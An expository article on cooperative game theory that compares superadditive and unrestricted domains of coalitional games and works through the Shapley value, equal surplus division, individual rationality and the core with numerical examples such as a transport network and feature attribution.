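# Superadditive and unrestricted coalitional games: how the choice of domain changes which allocation axioms can hold

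## What is a coalitional game, and when is it superadditive?

A coalitional game, the basic object of cooperative game theory, specifies how much each possible group of players could earn by working together. The best-known problem in the field is how to split the total when all the players cooperate. Lloyd Shapley proposed the most widely used solution in 1953. Economists have since applied it to shared costs and property rights, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) lists newer uses in statistics, in interpreting machine-learning models and in crediting online advertisements for the customers they bring in.

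Theorists usually defend a rule for dividing the players' joint earnings by appealing to axioms, which are requirements such as that the players together receive exactly what they earned. How restrictive an axiom is depends on the games it covers. Many authors admit only superadditive games, in which separate groups never lose by merging, while others admit every game. If only one rule satisfies a list of axioms in one of these settings, several rules or none may satisfy it in the other.

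### Games, worths and rules

A coalitional game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S (every subset of N), with v(∅) = 0. This number is the worth of S, the amount its members can earn without help from outsiders. The set N of all players is called the grand coalition. Payoffs are transferable, which means the members of a coalition can divide its worth however they like, so these games are often called "TU-games", for transferable utility. We write v(12) for v({1,2}).

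This definition does not require the worths to be related to one another. Any list of seven numbers, including negative ones, defines a three-player game. In an advertising example from Basteck and Huettner, email alone has a worth of −10 because customers see it as spam, but email and search ads together have a worth of 40.

A game is superadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint coalitions S and T. If S earns 3 and T earns 4, the merged group must earn at least 7. The game is strictly superadditive if the inequality is strict whenever S and T are both non-empty.

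An allocation rule is a function that assigns a payoff to each player in every game in its domain. The unrestricted domain contains all games on the player set N, and the superadditive domain contains only those that are superadditive.

- Shapley value: Sh_i(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
- Equal division: ED_i(v) = v(N) / n
- Equal surplus division: ESD_i(v) = v({i}) + [ v(N) − Σ_j v({j}) ] / n

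The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the Shapley formula is player i's marginal contribution to S. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time and each collects what his arrival adds to the worth of those already there. The coefficient of the marginal contribution is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, so the Shapley value is the average amount a player collects over all orders. Equal division splits the total equally and ignores everything else about the game. Equal surplus division first gives each player what he could have earned alone, then splits the rest equally. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, describe this rule as egalitarian only about the gains from cooperation.

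In a two-player game with v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 12, player 1 adds 10 if he arrives first and 12 if he arrives second, while player 2 adds 0 if he arrives first and 2 if he arrives second. The Shapley value averages these contributions, which gives (11, 1). Equal division gives (6, 6). Equal surplus division gives each player his own worth plus half the surplus of 12 − 10 − 0 = 2, which is again (11, 1). The Shapley value and equal surplus division agree in every two-player game, because the average of v(1) and v(12) − v(2) is always v(1) plus half the surplus. They can differ only when there are at least three players.

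### Four axioms

Shapley's theorem made four axioms standard. Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to v(N). Equal treatment requires players i and j to receive the same payoff whenever v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither of them. Additivity requires each player's payoff in v + w to be the sum of that player's payoffs in v and w, where v + w is the game in which each coalition S earns v(S) + w(S). The null player axiom gives zero to any player i who never changes a coalition's worth by joining it, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i.

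Terms vary between papers. Basteck and Huettner call equal treatment "symmetry". Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, calls a null player a "dummy". Casajus and Huettner reserve "dummy" for a player who always adds exactly his own worth, whether or not that worth is zero.

All three rules satisfy efficiency, equal treatment and additivity on any domain, but they differ in how they treat a null player, one who contributes nothing to any coalition. If a null player joins the two-player game above as player 3, then v(1) = v(13) = 10, v(12) = v(123) = 12 and every other coalition earns 0. The Shapley value becomes (11, 1, 0), which leaves the first two players' shares unchanged. Equal division gives everyone 4. Equal surplus division splits the surplus of 2 three ways and gives the players 10⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, so the null player receives a third of what the other two gained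 by cooperating. On the unrestricted domain, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the first three axioms and also gives null players nothing.

### Unanimity games and dividends

Most proofs in this field break a game into simple pieces. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T gives worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition, and they form a basis, so every game can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are called the game's dividends, or Harsanyi dividends after John Harsanyi, and are calculated from the smallest coalitions upwards. A single player's dividend is that player's own worth. The dividend of a larger coalition S is v(S) minus the sum of the dividends of all its non-empty proper subsets, which is the part of S's worth that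 its smaller coalitions do not account for.

The three-player majority game shows how this goes. Any two players, or all three, earn 1, and a single player earns nothing. The single players have dividend 0, and each pair has dividend 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The three pairs then account for 3 between them, while the grand coalition earns only 1, so its dividend is 1 − 3 = −2. Hence

v = u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − 2u_123.

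As a check, the coalition {1,2} contains only the pair 12, so it earns 1, and the grand coalition earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1.

The decomposition also makes the Shapley value quick to compute. In u_T the players outside T are null and the players inside T are interchangeable, so the Shapley value assigns 1/|T| to each member of T and zero to everyone else. By additivity, a player's Shapley value in any game is the sum of each coalition's dividend divided by its size, taken over all coalitions that contain the player. In the majority game, each player gets ½ from each of two pairs and −⅔ from the grand coalition, for a total of ⅓.

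Every unanimity game is superadditive, because two disjoint coalitions cannot both contain T. The majority game is also superadditive, because two disjoint coalitions cannot both have a majority. But its piece −2u_123 is not superadditive on its own, because {1,2} and {3} each earn 0 separately but −2 together. A superadditive game can therefore have a piece that is not superadditive.

### Neighbouring classes of games

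Superadditivity is one of several related conditions, and papers differ in which they assume. The best-known stronger condition is convexity, which requires v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all S and T. When S and T are disjoint, v(S ∩ T) = 0 and the condition reduces to superadditivity. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, recalls that a game is convex exactly when each player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition he joins grows. The majority game is superadditive, but it is not convex because player 1 adds 1 to {2} and nothing to {2,3}.

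Requiring every dividend to be nonnegative is stronger still. *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (2022) calls such games positive and notes that they are all convex. These classes can be told apart using three-player games in which single players earn 0, each pair earns 1, and the grand coalition earns t. The game is superadditive once t reaches 1 and convex once t reaches 2, but it is positive only once t reaches 3, because the grand coalition's dividend is t − 3.

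Zero-monotonicity is one of two weaker conditions that matter as much as superadditivity. A game is zero-monotonic if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) whenever i is outside S, which is superadditivity restricted to mergers with a single player. Pintér calls the same inequality weak superadditivity. With three players it is equivalent to superadditivity, because one of any two disjoint non-empty coalitions must have only one player. With four players, a game can be zero-monotonic without being superadditive. Suppose a coalition earns 1 if it contains {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and 0 otherwise. Each player earns 0 alone and adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, so the game is zero-monotonic. It is not superadditive, because the two pairs earn a total of 2 apart but only 1 together.

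A game is cohesive if no partition of the players has a total worth above v(N). Every superadditive game is cohesive, since merging the parts of a partition one at a time never lowers the total worth. The converse fails because cohesion only compares partitions with the grand coalition, so smaller coalitions can still lose worth by merging. Suppose players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone, but only 1 in total as a pair because they get in each other's way. Player 3 earns nothing alone but can coordinate them, so that v(123) = 2 and v(13) = v(23) = 1. This game is cohesive but not superadditive, since v(12) is less than v(1) + v(2).

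A game is monotone if a larger coalition never earns less than a smaller one inside it. Superadditive games can fail this when a player has negative worth. With v(1) = 10, v(2) = −4 and v(12) = 7, the pair earns more than the sum of 6, but less than player 1 earns alone. If all worths are non-negative, superadditivity implies monotonicity, and *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) relies on this implication for games whose worths are all 0 or 1. Monotonicity, however, does not even guarantee that the grand coalition earns as much as the players could by splitting up. Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019), in *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, describe a transport network whose nodes belong to three players. A coalition earns 8 for carrying one unit of a good, minus the cost of the cheapest route through its own nodes. The worths are v(1) = 3, v(2) = 0, v(3) = 2, v(12) = 5, v(13) = 3,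 v(23) = 4 and v(123) = 6. The game is monotone because extra nodes never reduce what a coalition can earn, but player 1 alone and the pair 23 earn 7 between them, one more than the grand coalition.

| Game | Convex | Superadditive | Zero-monotonic | Cohesive | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player majority | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| v(1) = 10, v(2) = −4, v(12) = 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
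| Two players and a coordinator | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Four players, worth 1 with pair 12 or 34 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Transport network | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Superadditivity" also names some axioms about solutions. One such axiom requires that an acceptable allocation of v plus an acceptable allocation of w be acceptable in v + w. These axioms do not concern whether the games themselves are superadditive.

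### What a smaller domain does to an axiom

In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) suggest identifying an axiom with the set of all rules that satisfy it. They develop this idea for voting rules, but it carries over directly to allocation rules. Imposing several axioms then means intersecting their sets. The result is a characterisation if exactly one rule remains and an impossibility theorem if none does. Endriss and Schmidtlein treat the domain as part of the rule rather than as an axiom, because a function needs a set of inputs before one can ask how it behaves.

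Each of the four axioms above applies to every game, or every pair of games, in the domain, so a smaller domain gives it fewer cases in which to fail. A rule that satisfies an axiom on all games therefore also satisfies it on the superadditive ones, but the reverse need not hold. For example, no rule on the unrestricted domain satisfies both efficiency and individual rationality, which requires that each player get at least their own worth. If v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1, no division of 1 gives both players at least 1. On the superadditive domain, equal surplus division satisfies both axioms because the surplus is never negative.

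This reasoning depends on the axioms being "for every" statements. Endriss and Schmidtlein's catalogue includes a different kind of voting axiom, nonimposition, which requires each alternative to be the sole winner in at least one profile of votes. Shrinking the domain makes that axiom harder to satisfy, because it may remove the only profile in which some alternative wins alone. The standard axioms for allocation rules contain no such existence claim.

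A characterisation combines an existence claim (this rule satisfies the axioms) with a uniqueness claim (no other rule does). If existence holds on a domain, it also holds on every smaller one, but uniqueness may not. In Pintér's example, Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value on the class of monotone games but not on the class of strictly monotone games, in which every extra player strictly raises the worth. Strictly monotone games have no null players, so the null player axiom excludes no rules, and equal division also satisfies all four axioms.

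Uniqueness on a smaller domain does not carry over to a larger one either. On the domain of games in which all players are interchangeable, efficiency and equal treatment alone imply that every player receives v(N)/n. On the domain of all games, the Shapley value, equal division, equal surplus division and many other rules satisfy both axioms. Pintér concludes that one has to examine each class of games separately. This matters because Shapley stated his 1953 theorem for superadditive games, whereas Feys, like most recent authors, states it for all games.

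Restricting the domain weakens axioms that relate several games, though less visibly than it weakens axioms about one game at a time. Additivity links three games, v, w and v + w, and applies only if all three belong to the domain. Béal and colleagues note that sums and positive multiples of superadditive games are superadditive, so adding never leads out of the domain, but subtracting can. We can write a two-player game as the list (v(1), v(2), v(12)). The game (1, 1, 3) is superadditive, and it is the sum of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Additivity therefore ties the payoffs in (1, 1, 3) to those in (1, 1, 1) on the unrestricted domain, but not on the superadditive domain, which excludes (1, 1, 1). The same problem arises when the majority game v is written as u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − 2u_123, because −2u_123 is not superadditive. However, moving that term to the other side gives v + 2u_123 = u_12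 + u_13 + u_23, which involves only superadditive games.

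## Why is superadditivity so often assumed, and where does it fail?

The superadditivity assumption goes back to the book that founded the field, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Rather than take each coalition's worth as given, they calculated it from a game of strategy, in which each player chooses a course of action and the rules turn those choices into payoffs. They first did this for zero-sum games, where one side can win only what the other side loses.

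### Worth as a guarantee

In a zero-sum game, the players outside a coalition S gain whatever S loses, so S has to expect them to unite against it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore treated S and the outsiders as two opponents. The worth v(S) is the largest total that the members of S can guarantee themselves by planning their actions together, whatever the outsiders do. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this as what S can "assuredly win".

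Suppose each of three players names one of the other two. If two players name each other, the third pays ½ to each of them, and otherwise nobody pays. A single player is worth −1, because the other two can always name each other. Any pair is worth 1, and all three together are worth 0. These worths are superadditive because two players are worth 1 as a pair but −2 in total as single players, and the 0 for all three equals the pair's 1 plus the third player's −1.

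The general proof takes only a few steps, and *The (a,S)-Characteristic Function* (Marchi, 1971) uses the same idea for a wider class of games.

1. Let S and T be disjoint. Some joint plan x guarantees S at least v(S), and some joint plan y guarantees T at least v(T).
2. Suppose S and T merge, and their members simply follow x and y.
3. The members of S still get at least v(S), because x works against anything the players outside S do, and that includes T following y.
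4. For the same reason, the members of T still get at least v(T).
5. The merged group can therefore guarantee itself v(S) + v(T). Its worth is the most it can guarantee, so v(S ∪ T) is at least that large.

Marchi's wider class covers coalitions in which only some members coordinate while the rest act independently. Superadditivity then needs extra conditions. One is that everyone who coordinated within S or within T still does so in S ∪ T, so the theorem doesn't cover mergers that end existing coordination.

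Conversely, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that every superadditive function is the list of worths of some game of strategy, and Marchi describes the game they used. Each player names a coalition that includes himself. If all the members of a coalition R name R, each receives v(R)/|R|, while a player whose choice the others do not match receives only his own worth. The members of R can secure v(R) by all naming R, and superadditivity ensures that they cannot do better by naming smaller groups. If v were not superadditive, some coalition could collect more than v assigns to it by splitting into smaller groups whose members each name their own group, so the game's worths would differ from v. In the original theory, then, superadditivity is a theorem, so only superadditive functions can describe a game.

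The five steps never use the fact that the game is zero-sum. But the zero-sum setting makes a guarantee a sensible measure of worth, because in other games the outsiders don't always gain by hurting S. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this when they extended the calculation to other games. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, quotes their admission that the outsiders' desire to harm S is "by no means obvious". They replied that threats can extract compensation, and that the real justification would be "success in examples". Shapley adds that the worths are too pessimistic if carrying out the threats would badly hurt the players who make them.

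In Ray's example, two firms in a market each choose how much to produce. Either firm can flood the market until the other makes no profit, so each has a guaranteed worth of zero. But flooding the market also ruins the firm that does it, so a firm that leaves negotiations can expect the positive profit it would make under ordinary competition.

If we use that expected profit as the worth, superadditivity can fail. Suppose three firms have no production costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium each produces 3 units, the price is 3 and each earns 9. If two of them merge, the merged firm and its rival each produce 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, so the merged firm earns less than the 18 its two parts earned before. It would still earn 18 if it produced 6 units and the rival kept producing 3, but against a rival producing 3 it would do better to cut its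 output to 4.5. The rival expects a cut and produces more. Having its parts act as before therefore guarantees a merged coalition their combined worth only if outsiders do not react to the merger, or if the worths already assume that outsiders do as much harm as they can.

### From theorem to definition

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, uses the worths of coalitions and leaves out the players' strategies. In the introduction, Shapley explains that his work rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory up to the point where they introduce characteristic functions, their name for v. He lists the assumptions he inherits, including that these functions represent games adequately. He then defines a game as any function v with v(∅) = 0 and v(S) ≥ v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∖ T) for all S and T. This inequality is superadditivity written in terms of the parts of S inside and outside T, so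 a function that violates it is not a game under his definition.

That is why Shapley stated his theorem only for superadditive games. In *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975), Pradeep Dubey gave a new proof that covers all games. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) still included a condition on disjoint coalitions in the definition of a game.

### What the assumption buys

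When worths are not derived from a game of strategy, superadditivity needs a separate justification. The usual one is step 2 of the proof with the strategies removed. A merged group can always let its parts go on as before, so its worth is at least the sum of theirs.

Shapley's 1967 paper includes a market where superadditivity clearly holds. Some traders own a right glove and others a left glove, and each matched pair sells for a dollar. A group with two right gloves and one left glove earns 1, as does a group with one right glove and two left gloves. If the groups merge, they earn 3, because their spare gloves make a third pair. In another of Shapley's models, landowners pool their plots and their labour. He chose a production function under which any coalition does best by farming all its land as a single unit.

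Assuming superadditivity mainly gives a reason to divide v(N), the worth of the grand coalition. Every superadditive game is cohesive, meaning that no partition of the players earns more in total than the grand coalition, though cohesion alone would be enough to justify dividing v(N). Béal and colleagues point out that if some partition earns more, we can hardly assume that all the players will join together.

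Superadditivity does not guarantee that all the players will cooperate. Aumann and Drèze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), report an example by Michael Maschler in which single players earn 0, each pair earns 8 and all three earn 9. The game is superadditive, and by symmetry the three players would presumably get 3 each. But if players 1 and 2 meet for lunch without player 3, they can agree to take 4 each. They could offer player 3 ½ and share the remaining 8½, which would make all three better off. They hesitate because once player 3 joins the negotiation, he can bargain with either of them, and they cannot predict the result.

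A calculation in Ray's notes explains his caution. In a three-player game where every pair can earn a, a division of v(N) that no pair wants to abandon must give each pair at least a. Adding the three pairs' payoffs counts every player twice, so v(N) must be at least 3a/2. With a = 8 this requires 12, but the grand coalition earns only 9, so under any division some pair can do better by leaving.

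Aumann and Drèze also describe groups that stay apart for reasons not included in the coalitions' worths. The United States could probably hire every academic in a small country like Israel at a much higher salary, but the professors stay because they prefer to live at home. A theorist could subtract the value of living at home from the worth of any coalition that requires a move. In salary bargaining, this would penalise the professors most attached to their country, since they could not credibly threaten to leave. The professors might agree to keep such preferences out of the bargaining. Purely monetary worths would then describe their situation better, and the game may be superadditive because those worths exclude the preference for living at home.

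### When acting together earns less

Aumann and Drèze call superadditivity "intuitively rather compelling" but explain that it can fail because acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or because the players may not want to do it. Earlier writers had used such obstacles to explain why players form separate groups, while still calculating worths as if the obstacles did not exist. Aumann and Drèze object that this is inconsistent. If poor communication prevents a coalition from forming, its members cannot threaten to form it when they bargain, so its worth should reflect the difficulty. If antitrust law forbids coalitions above a certain size, Aumann and Drèze would set the worth of every larger coalition to minus infinity.

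They also argue that merging can change how people behave. Two independent farmers who merge and share the proceeds may both work less hard and so produce less, even if they divide the labour more efficiently.

For example, suppose a farmer who puts in effort e grows a crop worth 20e and bears a personal cost of 10e². On his own he chooses e = 1 and is left with 10, so two separate farmers have 20 between them. If they merge, specialisation raises the crop to 22 per unit of effort, but each farmer keeps only half of what his own effort adds, or 11 per unit, so he chooses e = 0.55. The total crop is worth 24.2 and their efforts cost them 6.05. This leaves them with 18.15, less than the 20 they had separately, even though each unit of effort is 10% more productive.

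Computer scientists who study cooperation among software agents stress the cost of coordination, since larger groups exchange more messages and face a harder planning problem. Suppose that an agent earns 10 alone, that each member after the first saves the group 6, and that keeping any two members in contact costs 4. A pair earns 20 + 6 − 4 = 22, which is more than its members earn apart. Three agents earn 30 + 12 − 12 = 30, less than the 32 that a pair and a single agent earn, and four agents earn 40 + 18 − 24 = 34, less than the 44 that two pairs earn. Finding the partition with the highest total is then a computational problem, known as coalition structure generation. Ten agents already have 115,975 possible partitions. Ray says superadditivity may not be a good assumption in matching models either, where output depends on the size of the group as well as its members' abilities.

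A defender of superadditivity can answer many of these examples. The farmers could formally merge but keep working their own land for their own profit, and the software agents could agree not to communicate. On this view, v(S) should be the most that the members of S can earn under any arrangement, including splitting up, which makes superadditivity true by definition.

But the members of a coalition must also be free to divide its worth as they like. The farmers earn 20 only if neither has to share his crop. They could agree on a fixed payment before planting, which would not weaken anyone's incentive to work, but Aumann and Drèze note that transfers may themselves be illegal, restricted or costly. If the separate groups cannot pay each other, nobody can divide their combined earnings. Whether the defence succeeds therefore depends on which arrangements and payments are open to the players.

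### One route, one plant

In many applications, the formula for v gives what a coalition earns by acting together, and nobody has asked whether its members could earn more apart. In the transport network of Béal and colleagues, for example, a coalition's worth is 8 minus the cost of carrying one unit along its cheapest route. Player 1 has a direct route that costs 5, player 3 has a direct route that costs 6, and player 2 owns a junction that can connect their networks.

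Players 1 and 3 have worths of 3 and 2 on their own, because each can ship a unit. Together they have a worth of only 3, because the formula counts only the cheaper route, which is player 1's. The same thing happens when all three players join. Their cheapest route runs from player 1's starting point through the junction to player 3's destination and costs 2, so v(N) = 6. If they split up, player 1 could earn 3 on his own route, while players 2 and 3 could earn 4 by shipping another unit through the junction at a cost of 4. The total would be 7, because they would ship two units instead of one.

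This network is one example of a general result. Béal and colleagues cite a theorem by Fragnelli and others that the games arising from shortest-path problems are exactly the monotone games. Every monotone game, superadditive or not, can therefore be produced by some network.

In their other example, three agents want 1, 2 and 3 units of a product, and producing q units costs C(q) = 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. The final 2 is a fixed cost, which agents pay only once if they produce together. The squared term makes each additional unit cost more than the last, which favours smaller plants.

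| Who produces together | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All three | 19.4 |
| 1 and 2; 3 alone | 18.7 |
| 1 and 3; 2 alone | 19.0 |
| 2 and 3; 1 alone | 19.9 |
| Nobody | 20.1 |

Producing a and b units in one plant rather than two changes the cost by 3ab/10 − 2, so a merger saves money only if ab is below 20/3. Any two of the agents would save money by merging, since the products of their demands are 2, 3 and 6. But once agents 1 and 2 have merged, they want 3 units between them and agent 3 also wants 3, which gives a product of 9. Adding agent 3 to their plant saves the fixed cost of 2 but raises the other costs by 2.7, so the total cost rises from 18.7 to 19.4.

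To turn costs into worths, Béal and colleagues let v(S) be the amount that the members of S save by producing together rather than individually. Single agents then have a worth of 0, the pair 12 a worth of 1.4 and the grand coalition a worth of only 0.7. The defender's reply works well here, because the agents can open two plants and, if they can also make payments to one another, share the lower cost. The game fails to be superadditive because C is the cost of running one plant.

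### Features in a prediction model

The argument that merged coalitions can go on as before is much weaker in statistics and machine learning, where the players are often the input variables, or features, of a prediction model. *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a game. Suppose a model predicts how likely a loan applicant is to default. To find the worth of a set S of features, one fixes those features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from each record in the data, and averages the resulting predictions. The average for the empty set is usually not zero, so one subtracts it from every worth to get v(∅) = 0. The Shapley value of this game is the basis of SHAP, the most widely used method for dividing a prediction among its features.

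Redundant features break superadditivity. Suppose a model outputs 1, predicting a fire, if either of two smoke detectors goes off, and 0 otherwise. In half of the records both detectors went off, and in the other half neither did, so the average prediction is ½. For a record in which both went off, knowing about either detector or both raises the prediction from ½ to 1. Each detector therefore has a worth of ½, and so does the pair, whereas superadditivity would require the pair to have a worth of at least 1. Redundant predictors also break it when worth is the share of variation that a set of predictors explains. If people's height explains 60% of the variation in their weight, then height in inches and height in centimetres each have a worth of 0.6, and so do the two together.

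Features can also work against each other. Hiraki and colleagues note that the features' separate contributions may add up to a positive number when the total to be divided is negative, or the reverse. This would happen if two medicines each raised a patient's predicted chance of recovery by 10 percentage points when taken alone, but together lowered it by 5. The worths would be v(1) = v(2) = 10 and v(12) = −5.

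Basteck and Huettner suggest that the unrestricted domain may be appropriate for statistics. They note briefly that features do not act on their own initiative, and that the person who might manipulate such a game is the modeller. This also undermines the usual case for superadditivity, which is about groups that can choose to carry on separately. In the transport network, the players really could earn 7 by splitting up. Two smoke detectors cannot make that choice. Their separate worths add up to 1 because the sum counts the same information twice, and rearranging the detectors would not turn ½ into 1. Feature attribution also does not need superadditivity to justify dividing v(N), because the model already uses all its features and v(N) is the quantity the modeller set out to explain, the difference between the model's prediction and the average.

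## Which guarantees can a rule give only on superadditive games?

Firms, farmers and shippers can usually refuse to take part in a game, unlike the features in a prediction model. A player i has a reason to refuse if he would receive less than v({i}), his worth on his own. Individual rationality removes that reason by requiring that every player receive at least this amount.

### What a single player can count on

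No rule can guarantee both efficiency and individual rationality on the unrestricted domain, because the players' individual worths can add up to more than v(N). If they add up to v(N) or less, a rule can give each player his own worth and divide the rest into non-negative shares. *Hyperadditive Games and Applications to Networks or Matching Problems* (Bahel, 2019) uses the standard term "imputation" for an efficient, individually rational division. A game therefore has an imputation exactly when v(N) ≥ Σ_j v({j}). Every cohesive game, and therefore every superadditive game, meets this condition.

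Equal surplus division is individually rational under exactly the same condition, since

ESD_i(v) − v({i}) = [ v(N) − Σ_j v({j}) ] / n.

The right-hand side is the same for every player, so either all players get at least their own worth or all fall short by the same amount. Equal surplus division is therefore individually rational in every game where an efficient rule can be individually rational.

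The Shapley value gives each player i at least v({i}) if v is superadditive. For any coalition S without i, superadditivity implies v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}), so i's marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is at least v({i}). The Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is also at least v({i}). This proof uses superadditivity only for mergers with a single player, so it covers all zero-monotonic games. These include some games that are not superadditive, such as the four-player game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains {1, 2} or {3, 4} and 0 otherwise.

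Equal division can violate individual rationality even on the superadditive domain. In the two-player game with v(1) = 10, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 12, it gives player 1 only 6, less than the 10 that player 1 can get alone. A narrower domain would not help much, because this game has dividends 10, 0 and 2 and is therefore a positive game, which puts it in the smallest of the classes introduced earlier. Equal division is individually rational only if no player's own worth exceeds v(N)/n.

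On superadditive games, the Shapley value and equal surplus division both give each player at least what he could earn alone, so any weighted average of the two does too. Béal and colleagues call these averages consensus values. Averaging the Shapley value with equal division loses this guarantee, however small the weight on equal division. In the superadditive game with v(1) = v(12) = 10 and v(2) = 0, the Shapley value gives player 1 10 and equal division gives him 5, so any mixture of the two gives him less than the 10 he could earn alone.

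How much a violation of individual rationality matters depends on whether the players can leave. In the game with two smoke detectors, each detector is worth ½ alone, and the pair is also worth ½. The Shapley value splits the pair's worth equally, so each detector gets ¼, which is half its own worth. This shortfall is harmless because detectors can't leave.

### The transport network again

In the transport network, the players can leave. The table gives their individual worths, and the coalition worths are v(12) = 5, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 4 and v(123) = 6. The individual worths add up to 5, so the three players together have a surplus of 1.

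| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own worth | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 8/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Equal surplus division | 10/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| Equal division | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only equal surplus division is individually rational here. Equal division gives player 1 a third less than he could earn by shipping along his own route. The Shapley value gives players 1 and 3 each ⅓ less than their own worths.

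Player 1's average marginal contribution is less than 3 because he adds less than 3 whenever player 3 arrives before him. The formula for v lets a coalition ship only one unit, and player 3 can already ship it. Player 1 adds 3 if he arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders. He adds 5 if he joins player 2 alone, 1 if he joins player 3 alone, and 2 if he arrives last, which also happens in two orders. The average is (3 + 3 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 2)/6 = 8/3.

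This game is not cohesive, but even in a cohesive game the Shapley value can give players less than they earn alone. In the earlier example, two players can each earn 1 alone but only 1 as a pair, and a coordinator raises their total to 2. Player 1 adds 1 in five of the six orders and nothing when he joins player 2 before the coordinator arrives, so his Shapley value is 5/6, less than the 1 he earns alone. The same is true of player 2, and the coordinator gets the remaining 1/3. Equal surplus division gives (1, 1, 0), because the individual worths already add up to v(N).

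### What a group can count on

Individual rationality protects only single players. In the transport network, equal surplus division gives players 2 and 3 a total of 8/3, although they could earn 4 as a pair. The core consists of the efficient payoff vectors x for which Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so that no coalition could do better by leaving.

If a game is not cohesive, its core is empty. In the transport network, player 1 and the pair 23 would demand 7 between them, but there is only 6 to divide. Superadditivity rules out this kind of conflict between separate groups, but not between overlapping ones. In the three-player majority game, Ray calculates that a division no pair wants to abandon needs a total of at least 3/2, but v(N) is only 1. Since this game is superadditive and its core is empty, no rule can guarantee a core division on every superadditive game.

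Bondareva and Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to be non-empty, which the lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* derive from linear programming. Give every non-empty coalition S a weight λ_S ≥ 0 such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing him add up to 1. One can think of the weights as the shares of a working day that the players spend in each coalition. A game is balanced if

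Σ_S λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such choice of weights. In the majority game, every player can spend half the day with each of the other two. The three pairs then have weight ½ each and earn 3/2 in total, more than the grand coalition earns in a full day.

The proof of the theorem starts from the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition. By linear programming duality, this minimum equals the largest value of Σ_S λ_S v(S) over all balanced weights λ_S. The core is non-empty if v(N) is at least this minimum, which is the balancedness condition.

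A partition is a special case in which each of its coalitions has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, so every balanced game is cohesive. A balanced game need not be superadditive. The game with the coordinator is not superadditive, but its core contains only the division (1, 1, 0). Raising the worth of the pair 12 from 1 to 2 would leave this core unchanged, because players 1 and 2 must each receive at least 1 anyway. A theorem by Aumann and Drèze, included in the lecture notes, implies that in every cohesive game, if a smaller coalition could earn more by splitting up, raising its worth to that amount does not affect the core. In the game with the coordinator, however, raising the pair's worth to 2 changes the Shapley value from (5/6, 5/6, ⅓) to (1, 1, 0).

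Even when a superadditive game has a nonempty core, the Shapley value may lie outside it. In Shapley's glove market with three traders, player 1 owns the only left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right one. If player 3 got anything, players 1 and 2 would receive less than the 1 they can earn together, so player 3 gets nothing in the core. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets nothing, so the core contains only (1, 0, 0). The Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which gives players 1 and 2 a total of 5/6, so they could gain 1/6 by leaving together.

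In a convex game this cannot happen. Suppose the players arrive in some order and each receives his marginal contribution. When a member of a coalition S arrives, the players already present include every member of S who came before him. By convexity, his contribution is at least as large as it would be if only the members of S were arriving. In that case their contributions would add up to v(S), so in the full order they receive at least v(S) in total. Each order therefore produces a division in the core, and so does the average over all orders, because averaging preserves the inequalities that define the core.

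Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the core to contain the Shapley value. In a three-player game where single players earn 0, each pair earns 1 and the grand coalition earns t, the Shapley value gives each player t/3. It lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty, which is when t ≥ 3/2, but the game is convex only when t ≥ 2.

Bahel tries to keep a core guarantee on a larger domain by changing the rule. Under the new rule, the average marginal value, players leave in a random order, and each takes the amount by which v(N) exceeds what the others could earn without him. The remaining players may still use his services if they pay him that amount, so one recalculates the worths of their coalitions before the next player leaves. Bahel calls a game hyperadditive if its worths are non-negative and it stays superadditive through all these recalculations. The average marginal value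 lies in the core of every such game.

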